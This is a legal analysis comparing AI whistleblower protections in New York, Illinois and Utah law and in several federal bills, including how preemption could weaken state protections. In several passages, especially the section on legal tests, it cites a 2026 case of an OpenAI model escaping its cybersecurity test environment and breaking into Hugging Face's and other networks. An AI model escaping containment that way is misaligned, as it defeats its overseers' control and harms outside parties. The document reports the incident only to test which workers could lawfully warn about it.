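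Deleting the section removed some protections from the bill. The section would have covered unpaid advisers and let employees go straight to the Attorney General. It would have barred developers from preventing disclosures as well as punishing them, and the ban on prevention could have helped workers bound by restrictive contracts. Because New York did not copy SB 53's whistleblower section, developers there have no state duty to run an anonymous reporting channel or to update the people who use it.

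Section 740 will become more useful to AI workers when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the act imposes new legal duties on developers. For instance, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An employee who reasonably believes the company missed this deadline could report it to the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the act, without having to show that anyone was in danger.

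### Illinois adds California's section

Illinois legislators began without a whistleblower section and added one later. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). She modeled it so closely on SB 53 that one clause still referred to incident reporting "to the State of California". But the bill's synopsis mentions no employee protections, and its definitions do not include "covered employee".

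The section appeared in SB 315, a separate bill led by Edly-Allen and Representative Dan Didech. A Senate floor amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly already contained the final wording. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, the bill had sponsors from both parties, passed the Senate on 21 May 2026 and passed the legislature on 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

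The enacted Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0538*, takes its definition of a covered employee from SB 53: "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". It therefore excludes the same people, including contractors and most of a developer's staff. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, but the new section does not protect those auditors if they report a danger.

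Section 20 of the act, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, repeats the main provisions of SB 53 almost unchanged. These provisions ban retaliation against covered employees, ban rules and contracts that stop them from reporting, and require developers to notify them of their rights. They protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act with reasonable cause. They also require large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for good-faith reports, update the reporter monthly, and report to officers and directors quarterly.

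Davis Wright Tremaine describes the anonymous channel as an improvement on California's law, but SB 53 already required it.

Illinois went further than SB 53 in two places. It added the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to the list of recipients. That agency also receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, so an employee who thinks the company left something out of a report can tell the officials who read it. SB 53 does not list California's equivalent agency.

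Illinois also extends SB 53's additional ban on restrictive contracts. In SB 53, that ban covers disclosures protected by § 1102.5, which means reports of lawbreaking. Illinois replaced § 1102.5 with its own Whistleblower Act, which also protects reports of danger. An Illinois developer therefore may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from disclosing a substantial and specific danger, even one that could never kill 50 people.

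The Illinois section covers fewer models than SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which apply to catastrophic risks from any foundation model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Illinois uses a single definition of catastrophic risk throughout the act, and that definition applies only to frontier models. A covered employee worried about a smaller model would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

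The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of SB 315, appears to contain a drafting error in its treatment of confidentiality. It exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but employees make their reports under section 20, and section 30 concerns the act's relationship to other laws. The intention is clear enough, but an employee deciding whether to report to the state would have reason to want the number corrected. The engrossed version also lacks an equivalent of the annual report on employees' disclosures that California's Attorney General must produce.

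### The amendment to Illinois's Whistleblower Act

SB 315 also amended section 15 of the state's general Whistleblower Act. A new subsection (e) forbids employers from punishing a worker who in good faith reports a violation of the new AI act or threatens to report one.

This protects far more people than section 20 does. It covers employees in any job, including recruiters and sales engineers, and requires good faith rather than reasonable cause. California also protects other employees who report violations, because it left § 1102.5 in place, but that law requires reasonable cause and lists who may receive a report.

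Subsection (e) does not list who may receive a report. Subsections (a) to (c), which protect reports about any kind of lawbreaking or danger, each specify recipients: public bodies holding an inquiry, government and law enforcement agencies, or supervisors, principal officers and board members. Subsection (d), which covers violations of a separate state law called the Illinois Bivens Act, also has no list. Taken literally, subsection (e) would protect an employee who told a journalist that a developer had broken the act. Neither SB 53 nor § 1102.5 expressly protects such a disclosure. A court might be reluctant to read subsection (e) so broadly, and an employee who relied on it before a court had ruled would be taking a considerable risk.

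A second uncertainty in the wording disadvantages employees. Subsections (a) to (c) protect a "good faith belief" that the employer has broken the law. Subsection (e), like (d), refers instead to disclosing a violation in good faith, and a developer could argue that this requires an actual violation. Employees who report to a government agency or a supervisor can avoid the problem by relying on subsections (b) and (c), which cover a suspected breach of any state law.

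Subsections (a) to (c) also protect employees who believe in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Illinois's general law thus has a looser standard of belief and a lower threshold of harm than the specialised section 20. An employee who honestly fears that a model will help someone kill ten people can report this to the state under the Whistleblower Act, but not under section 20.

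The Whistleblower Act also lets an employee report to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. Given the audit requirement, an employee might use this clause to raise a concern with the developer's outside auditor, though its drafters do not seem to have had AI audits in mind.

Section 20 mostly adds preventive measures for covered employees: the bans on restrictive contracts, the notices and the anonymous channel. These may encourage someone to speak before there is any retaliation to sue over.

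### Who can sue in Illinois

Unlike SB 53, Section 20 of the Illinois bill does not create a private right to sue. The bill also omits SB 53's provisions on temporary orders, attorney's fees and the burden of proof.

The act also sets no penalty for retaliation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but only for listed violations, which include failing to publish a required document, report an incident, obtain an audit or comply with the company's own framework. The list does not include retaliation, restrictive contracts or failure to provide an anonymous channel. The act also expressly does not create a private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue over violations.

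An employee who suffers retaliation must therefore rely on the older Whistleblower Act, which allows private suits. Subsection (e) makes it a breach of that act to punish someone for reporting a violation of the new one. If a developer conceals a critical safety incident and fires an engineer for reporting it to the Attorney General, the engineer can sue over the firing but not over the concealment, which is a matter for the Attorney General.

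The bar on private suits does not appear to block this route, though a developer might argue that it does because the same bill created subsection (e). The bar refers to "this Act", which the opening section identifies as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, whereas subsection (e) belongs to a different statute. Section 20 also expressly preserves the Whistleblower Act, and section 30 preserves existing rights and remedies.

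The two statutes leave a small gap in enforcement. Section 20 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to another covered employee with authority to investigate it. If that colleague is not a supervisor, officer or board member, the report does not clearly fit any part of the Whistleblower Act. The developer would violate section 20 by retaliating, but the employee would have no obvious way to enforce that section. It would be safer to send the same report to a supervisor or the state.

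The whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028. In the year between, an employee who sees the company ignore its own safety plan may have no violation of the new act to report, and would need to describe the problem as a danger or a false public statement.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The whistleblower provisions in the bill's introduced version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), share some phrases with SB 53 but differ on most points that matter to a worker.

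Fiefia's bill defined an employee as anyone who worked for a frontier developer for wages or other remuneration under a contract of hire. This clearly covered people in every department, not only safety staff, but it is less clear whether it covered independent contractors.

The danger test was also easier to meet. An employee had to reasonably believe that an act posed a "specific and substantial threat" to public health or safety, or to the health or safety of a minor. The bill defined catastrophic risk with California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but its whistleblower provisions did not use the term. An employee could therefore have reported a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, which SB 53's danger test does not cover. Employees could also have reported violations of the bill's safety and child-protection duties.

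The bill was stricter about where employees could report. They had to write to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and follow its procedures, or use the developer's internal reporting process. The bill did not list the Attorney General, federal agencies or ordinary conversations with a manager as reporting channels. The office could not reveal information likely to identify the employee, except in certain criminal proceedings.

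Employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for damages and an injunction. A court could have ordered reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and payment of legal costs and attorney's fees. SB 53 lists only injunctive relief and attorney's fees. Fiefia's bill required employees to sue within four years of the retaliation and within two years of when they knew or should have known the relevant facts.

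California's burden of proof was still better for workers. Utah's bill would have required the employee to prove that the employer acted because of the report, without then requiring the employer to prove anything by clear and convincing evidence. The employer could also have recovered its legal costs if the suit had no reasonable basis, or if the employee had knowingly or recklessly made false statements. That is a reasonable defence against bad claims, but it might also worry an honest employee with weak evidence.

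### The White House memo

Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee unanimously and was waiting for a floor vote in February, according to JD Supra, which also quoted Governor Spencer Cox as saying that regulation should be left to the states.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence message, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring itself "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called unfixable and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that the message went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate.

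The bill never received a floor vote. Fiefia blamed the memo in an interview for NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The timing supports that account, since the bill had cleared its committee with no votes against it. But the White House office did not explain its objections or mention whistleblowers. HB 286 is therefore evidence that a whistleblower clause can fail along with its bill, not that the administration opposed the clause.

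### Michigan and New Jersey

Michigan's 2025 frontier AI bill, HB 4668, also includes protections for employees. It had not become law by the time Illinois acted in mid-2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine listed only California and New York as earlier adopters.

In January 2025, the New Jersey Assembly passed a resolution urging generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect employees who raise concerns about risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*. The "Right to Warn" signatories also addressed their demands to the companies. Employees cannot sue under such a resolution if a company ignores it.

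### The state texts compared

| | New York: RAISE Act as introduced | New York: Labor Law § 740 | Illinois: SB 315, section 20 | Illinois: Whistleblower Act, section 15 | Utah: HB 286 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Legislature removed the section before passing the bill in June 2025 | In force | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; AI amendment takes effect 1 January 2027 | Died in 2026 without a floor vote |
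| Whom the law protects | All employees; corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Current and former employees; individual independent contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any job | All paid employees of frontier developers |
| What a worker may report | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger | A violation of the act; a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A violation of law, including the AI act; a substantial and specific danger | A violation of the bill's duties; a specific and substantial threat to the public or a minor |
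| What the worker must believe | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal channel | Good faith | Reasonable belief; good faith for the internal channel |
| Who may receive the report | The developer; Attorney General | A supervisor; a public body | State emergency agency; Attorney General; federal authorities; a person with authority over the employee; a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Government agencies; public inquiries; supervisors, officers and board members; no list for violations of the AI act | State AI office; the developer's internal process |
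| What the worker can recover | Temporary or preliminary orders; up to $10,000 through an Attorney General's suit | Front pay, a $10,000 civil penalty and punitive damages, among other remedies | No remedy of its own | Remedies through a private suit | Damages; reinstatement; double back pay; legal costs |
| Who must prove what | No rule of its own | Retaliation must be "because" of the report | No rule of its own | No special rule in section 15 | Worker must show that the employer acted because of the report |

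## Bill texts in Congress: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the bills that followed

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. Unlike the state bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) deals only with whistleblowers. It sets no safety duties for developers and has no threshold of computing power or revenue. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792* lists that bill as H.R. 3460. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows the Senate bill still in the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction.

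Three more federal texts followed in the summer of 2026. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, includes a whistleblower section that covers violations of law but may not cover dangers that break no law. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, does not ban retaliation. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

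| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same | No one; the bill has no ban on retaliation |
| What a worker may report | A violation of federal law connected with AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could expose a state-of-the-art system | A violation of federal law related to AI; possibly a danger, through a cross-reference | Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident |
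| What the worker must believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | No rule |
| Who may receive the report | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; supervisors; colleagues with apparent authority to investigate | The same | The Commerce Department |
| What the worker can recover | Reinstatement; double back pay; damages; legal fees | The same | Nothing |
| Who must prove what | Worker shows a contributing factor; employer must answer with clear and convincing evidence | The same | No rule |
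| Effect on state law | None | Three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development | Ban on new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Last recorded status | In committee, June 2026 | Discussion draft, August 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |

### Covered individuals

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects any "covered individual", a term that includes employees and independent contractors, current or former, whatever their job duties. A recruiter at a frontier developer qualifies just as a safety researcher does, and so does a freelance red-teamer, whom SB 53 leaves out. Unpaid advisers, whom SB 1047 covered, probably do not qualify, because the act defines an employer as someone who pays for the individual's work.

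The definition of an employer is otherwise very broad, covering any person or company engaged in commerce, including officers, agents and subcontractors. The act would therefore apply to a hospital whose staff distrust a diagnostic model, and to a testing company that punishes its own employee for reporting a client's model. It is less clear whether a developer would break the act by pressing a testing company to remove that employee, since the developer does not pay the employee. The act bans retaliation "directly or indirectly", which would help the employee's case.

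The act also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". This phrase would give a former researcher a strong claim if a developer cancelled their vested equity because they had gone to a regulator. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened former employees with the same loss for criticizing the company in general, not specifically for going to a regulator.

### Violations, dangers and security lapses

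One of the act's two meanings of "AI violation" is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This covers much more than catastrophic risk, and could include using a hiring model in a way that breaks federal discrimination law. It does not cover violations of state law, so an engineer who reported only that a developer had breached California's SB 53 would have to rely on that state's protections.

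The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This clause fills the gap LawAI illustrated with its example of a company that knowingly releases a model able to help with biological weapons. The tester in that example could go to the government without naming a law the company had broken.

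Taken literally, though, the clause covers reports about the company's response to a danger, not reports about the danger itself. This makes no difference once the company has released the model, but it could matter earlier, when the tester first shows a manager the results and nobody has had a chance to respond. A company that fired the tester immediately could argue that the warning did not concern an AI violation. The tester could reply that the lack of safeguards was already a failure, and would need only to reasonably believe this. The wording for federal employees avoids the problem because it protects disclosure of the danger itself.

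Workers may also report an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI comparable to the state of the art. They do not have to show that anyone has stolen anything, that the lapse broke a law or that the public is in danger. An employee who finds a frontier model's weights on a poorly secured server can report it straight away. Under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, by contrast, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The federal definition does not cover flaws that let users get round a model's safeguards, or security lapses involving models that have fallen behind the state of the art.

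### A standard from federal employment law

Grassley's bill takes its danger standard from the law that protects federal employees, which covers public health and safety, and adds national security. Unlike California's SB 53, which lists the kinds of catastrophe it covers and sets numerical thresholds, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not restrict how the harm could come about. An employee who reasonably believes that a medical chatbot is about to give fatal advice to ten patients could meet the bill's standard but not SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

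Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this standard suits AI better because the risks are so uncertain. They note that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger resulted from a catastrophic risk. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would have needed to show a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI was not handling it properly.

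The older standard gives workers less certainty in one respect, because a researcher and a developer could disagree in good faith about whether an odd test result is a "specific" danger. SB 53 uses a number instead, "more than 50 people", but it is hard to apply because a researcher seldom knows how many people a model might kill.

### Reports to Congress and inside the company

Workers may take information to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The act also protects those who start, assist in or testify in an investigation. SB 53 lists federal authorities as recipients without mentioning Congress, so a developer could dispute whether a senator's office counts. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, criticizes restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements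 for discouraging disclosures to Congress.

The federal bill would protect a worker who reports internally to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Under SB 53, a colleague who is not the worker's supervisor must be a covered employee who actually has that authority. The federal bill would therefore still protect a worker who made an understandable mistake about who handles safety complaints.

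Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require employers to set up an anonymous channel, tell staff about their rights or update people who file reports. It also does not mention workers who refuse to take part in illegal conduct, whom California's § 1102.5 protects.

### From the Labor Department to court

A worker who suffers retaliation must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under the procedures of an existing whistleblower law for aviation workers. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal district court, where either side can demand a jury.

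The act gives a worker three years to sue from when they learned or should have learned the relevant facts, and six years from the retaliation. It also bars any suit after ten years. That limit would be pointless if every claim expired after six years, so a court might conclude that a worker who discovers the facts late can sometimes sue after the sixth year.

But these deadlines apply only to the lawsuit. The act sets no deadline for the initial complaint to the Labor Department, so the aviation law's 90-day limit applies. An engineer who spent four months negotiating severance after a dismissal could lose the claim before the longer deadlines passed.

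The bill also takes its burden of proof from the aviation law, the same two-step test the California Supreme Court applied in *Lawson*. It applies this test to complaints before the Labor Department but does not repeat it for the lawsuit that may follow. A developer could therefore argue in court for a test less favourable to workers, although it would be strange for the same claim to become harder to prove because the department was slow.

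Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees and the cost of expert witnesses. SB 53 lists only injunctions and attorney's fees. Senior AI researchers often earn much of their income in shares, so the size of an award would depend heavily on whether a court counted lost equity as back pay, which the act doubles. If not, the worker could still claim the equity as compensatory damages or under the act's provision for "any other appropriate remedy".

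### Waivers, arbitration and secrecy

No contract, policy or condition of employment can waive the rights in the act. A researcher who signed OpenAI's old exit agreement could still bring a retaliation claim after going to a regulator. The same rule applies to agreements that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Congress can make such a rule much more easily than the states can, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements.

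SB 53 offers stronger protection because it forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent protected disclosures. Grassley's bill makes any waiver of the worker's rights unenforceable but does not penalise the company for proposing one. Such a waiver could still deter a worker who has no lawyer and may not know it is unenforceable.

The act may not protect a tester who gives an agency confidential results about a dangerous model whose release broke no law. It protects only a "lawful act", and the immunity in federal trade secret law covers only reports of suspected violations. The developer could therefore argue that the tester disclosed trade secrets unlawfully and so falls outside the act. The text does not rule out this argument, but a court might well reject it, since almost any useful warning about a model contains technical information and the danger clause would otherwise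 protect very little.

### The defence bill amendment

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often try to attach other legislation to it. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted amendment SA 6115 to the Senate's version, S. 4784. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", meaning it was on file but senators had not yet taken it up. Senators filed more than 230 amendments to the bill that day.

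Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They also write that it strengthens the earlier text by protecting contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. But the bill Grassley introduced in 2025 already covers current and former independent contractors and includes reinstatement and double back pay. The amendment may have reworded these protections, but it did not introduce them.

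The amendment was still pending on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that attaching the proposal to the defence bill gave it the best chance of reaching a vote.

### The Great American AI Act draft

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June, combines whistleblower protection with the kinds of duties found in state frontier laws. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside organisations to audit them.

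Section 113 copies most of Grassley's bill, including its coverage of contractors, list of recipients, remedies and ban on waivers. The important change is that it narrows the definition of an AI violation to violations of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. It drops the clause on failure to respond to a danger and the category of AI security vulnerabilities.

The U.S. House's official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the section as protecting workers who report "a violation of federal AI law". The bill's text also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, one of which covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

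A private-sector tester could argue that this cross-reference restores the danger standard. Section 113 covers employees and contractors of private companies, and the cross-reference would do almost nothing for them if it applied only to people who work for the government. A developer would reply that the paragraphs protect federal employees and job applicants, so a private worker's disclosure cannot be made "under" them. The summary supports the developer's reading. Even if the tester won, the borrowed standard would not cover dangers only to national security, which Grassley's bill does. A worker would have little reason to risk a career on such an indirect protection, and the drafters could remove the doubt by restoring the original clause.

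The new duties partly make up for the narrower definition. A developer that broke its published safety framework would violate federal law, and its staff could report that violation. Because the framework must address how the developer secures its model weights, many security lapses would become reportable violations.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps much of the draft's system of transparency and outside review but drops section 113. None of its nine sections forbids retaliation against workers. Obernolte introduced the bill and was also due to lead the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so Congress could pass both. On its own, the FRONTIER Act would create new federal duties without protecting the employees best placed to notice a breach.

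The act does offer a confidential way to report. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to set up a system through which developers or members of the public could report critical safety incidents. An employee could presumably use it as a member of the public. The department would have to limit access to the reports and review those from developers, but it could choose whether to review those from the public. Because the system covers only incidents, an employee who foresaw a danger or knew that the company had ignored its safety framework would have nowhere to report it under the act. The act also would not stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

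The bill's protections for outside reviewers are also incomplete. Developers could not make an auditor's payment depend on the results of an audit. Licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. They would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order over such a risk. But the bill does not protect an individual assessor whose employer objects to such a warning.

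### How preemption could weaken state protections

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, some state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

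Suppose that a San Francisco developer loses control of a model, someone is injured, and the company does not tell the state. A sales engineer finds out and informs California's Attorney General. SB 53 requires the company to report the incident, so the engineer is reporting a violation of state law, and § 1102.5 forbids the company to retaliate. If the FRONTIER Act displaced the state's reporting duty, § 1102.5 would still protect employees who report violations, because it is a general employment law. But the company's failure to report the incident would no longer violate an enforceable California duty.

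The FRONTIER Act would replace that duty with its own, requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Because § 1102.5 also protects reports that a company has broken a federal statute, the engineer would regain protection once the federal reporting system was running. But the department would have 180 days to set up that system, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Section 9 contains no matching delay, so the state duties could end months before the federal ones began.

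Some federal duties would give workers more to report. Theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The act would also require safety frameworks from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and had at least $50 million in revenue over three years. SB 53 requires them only from developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

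The federal FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements is narrower than SB 53's. It bans only knowing misstatements in the report that accompanies a new model, while SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. An employee who learned that an executive had misled journalists about a model's dangers could have a violation to report under SB 53 but not under the federal act, unless the statement also broke a general consumer protection law.

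State bans on retaliation would probably survive section 9, because firing an employee is not a matter of transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Survival is less certain for some related duties, such as SB 53's requirement that large developers tell an anonymous reporter every month what they have done about the report. Section 9 covers a developer's disclosures to any "person" about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that these updates qualify. California could answer that a duty already in force is not a "new" obligation. That argument might save much of SB 53, but it fits poorly with the ban, which covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them.

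The Great American AI Act draft would displace state law on a different basis, by barring states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. A developer could argue that this covers SB 53's whistleblower section, since the section applies only to companies that train frontier models, while California could argue that the section regulates employment. States could still enforce general whistleblower laws, such as § 1102.5 and New York's § 740, and rules on what happens once a model is deployed.

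If the developer's argument succeeded, a tester's protection would depend heavily on the state where they worked. New York's general law would still protect a tester who reported a substantial and specific danger. In California, a covered employee would lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger, and § 1102.5 would help only if the company had broken the law. That employee would be worse off than before Congress acted, unless a court read section 113's cross-reference generously. A tester in a state with no comparable law would gain protection for reports of federal violations.

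### One national rule, and its price

The draft's findings justify preemption by describing model development as a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness" that needs uniform federal oversight. A developer selling the same model in every state would file one set of reports and follow one definition of a serious incident.

Workers have their own reasons to want a national rule. A freelance red-teamer can qualify for protection in New York but not under California's SB 53 or § 1102.5 for the same work. A federal law could also protect reports to Congress and keep retaliation claims out of arbitration. None of this requires preempting state law. Grassley's bill has no preemption clause, so workers could use its protections alongside their state's. The argument for uniformity is much stronger for technical duties such as incident reports than for a ban on firing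 whistleblowers, because a company can obey such a ban everywhere without building a separate compliance system for each state.

In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote a letter opposing a trade in which Congress would grant AI whistleblower protections in exchange for preempting state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that President Trump and leading Republicans in Congress had wanted that year's defence bill to preempt state AI laws, but negotiators left this out of the compromise text after resistance from both parties. The coalition could oppose the trade and still want a federal whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley's office lists labour, consumer and whistleblower organisations among the supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, along with the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53.

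The two preemption proposals would affect AI workers differently. Combining Grassley's full text with the FRONTIER Act would probably leave most of them better protected than they are now. They would gain a right to report dangers, and federal duties would replace many of the state duties. Section 113 of the Great American AI Act offers workers much less, since it might protect only reports of lawbreaking while putting the best-known state protection for reports of danger in doubt.

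The draft's transparency duties, audit duties and preemption clause would all lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, but section 113, the ban on retaliation, would remain in force. States could then regulate model development again, and workers would have fewer kinds of federal AI violations to report. Breaches of any new state duties would not count as AI violations under section 113, so workers who reported them would again need state law to protect them.

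## Legal tests: who would be protected in a concrete case

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a breach that lasted days, after the model had allegedly entered several networks. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If it was foreseeable, someone in or near the company could have warned the authorities. Whether the law would have protected that person depends on their job, employer and the state they worked in.

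### Four people warn the attorney general

Suppose a large developer is a few weeks away from a similar test. Four people have good evidence that the model could get out and break into another company's systems:

- a researcher on the developer's safety team;
- an engineer at the developer who has no safety duties;
- a contract tester, a freelancer whom the developer pays directly;
- an evaluator, who works for an outside group that tests the model under an agreement with the developer.

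They expect a single breakout to cause about $2 billion in damage. The other company hosts software for hospitals, so patients could be in danger too. None of the four knows of any law the developer has broken. Each warns the state attorney general and loses work because of it.

The table gives the likely results if every text were in force, including the vetoed SB 1047, and each person worked in the state concerned. It also gives the words that decide each result.

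| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York § 740 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes: an "employee" | Yes: "responsible for assessing" the risk | Yes: section 20 and the Whistleblower Act | Yes: a "substantial and specific danger" | Probably: "failure to appropriately respond" |
| Engineer | Yes: an "employee" | Probably not: not "responsible" for the risk | Yes: Whistleblower Act, "an employee" | Yes: "whether or not within the scope" of job duties | Probably: any "employee" |
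| Contract tester | Probably: "involved with assessing" the risk | Probably not: must be "an employee" | Doubtful: must be "an employee" | Yes: "natural persons employed as independent contractors" | Probably: "an independent contractor" |
| Evaluator | Probably: the ban also binds "a contractor" of the developer | Probably not: the ban binds only "a frontier developer" | Probably not: the danger must come from a practice "of the employer" | Probably not: also "of the employer" | Probably against the outside group, which "pays"; doubtful against the developer |

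The researcher has the easiest case. Escape from a developer's control is one of the routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53, and $2 billion is well over its threshold. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) questions whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer hardly matters, because SB 53 also lets covered employees make these reports through the California attorney general's hotline, and it lists federal authorities separately.

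New York adds a step before a worker can go to a public body. Under section 740, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, the worker must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Workers can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act. With the test still weeks away, the researcher would be wise to tell a manager first. That would also help under S. 1792, which protects reports that a company failed to respond properly to a danger.

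The U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, probably covers a report to a state official. It lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which most naturally includes a state attorney general's office. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding state attorneys general to the list, so they evidently see some doubt. They wrote the analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders. A worker could avoid this uncertainty by sending the same warning to a member of Congress.

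The engineer is well protected everywhere except California. SB 53 covers the engineer only if a court reads "responsible" broadly, and § 1102.5 requires a violation of law. In the real case, there may have been a violation to report. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes claims of deception. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who had reasonable cause to believe that the company was making such statements could have reported them under § 1102.5 and included the warning about the model as evidence. To be protected for reporting only the danger, the engineer would have had to argue that the test itself was unlawful, perhaps as a public nuisance, which few engineers would think to do.

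In California, the contract tester is protected only if they count as an "employee". LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they do. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think that a good lawyer could bring some contractors within the law. Their best argument may be that California's Labor Code presumes a paid worker to be an employee unless the company proves otherwise, although it makes exceptions for many professionals. A freelancer who tests models for six developers would struggle to show that they are an employee. In New York, section 740 covers contractors "who are not themselves employers", so the same freelancer qualifies without having to show this, unless they have hired staff of their own.

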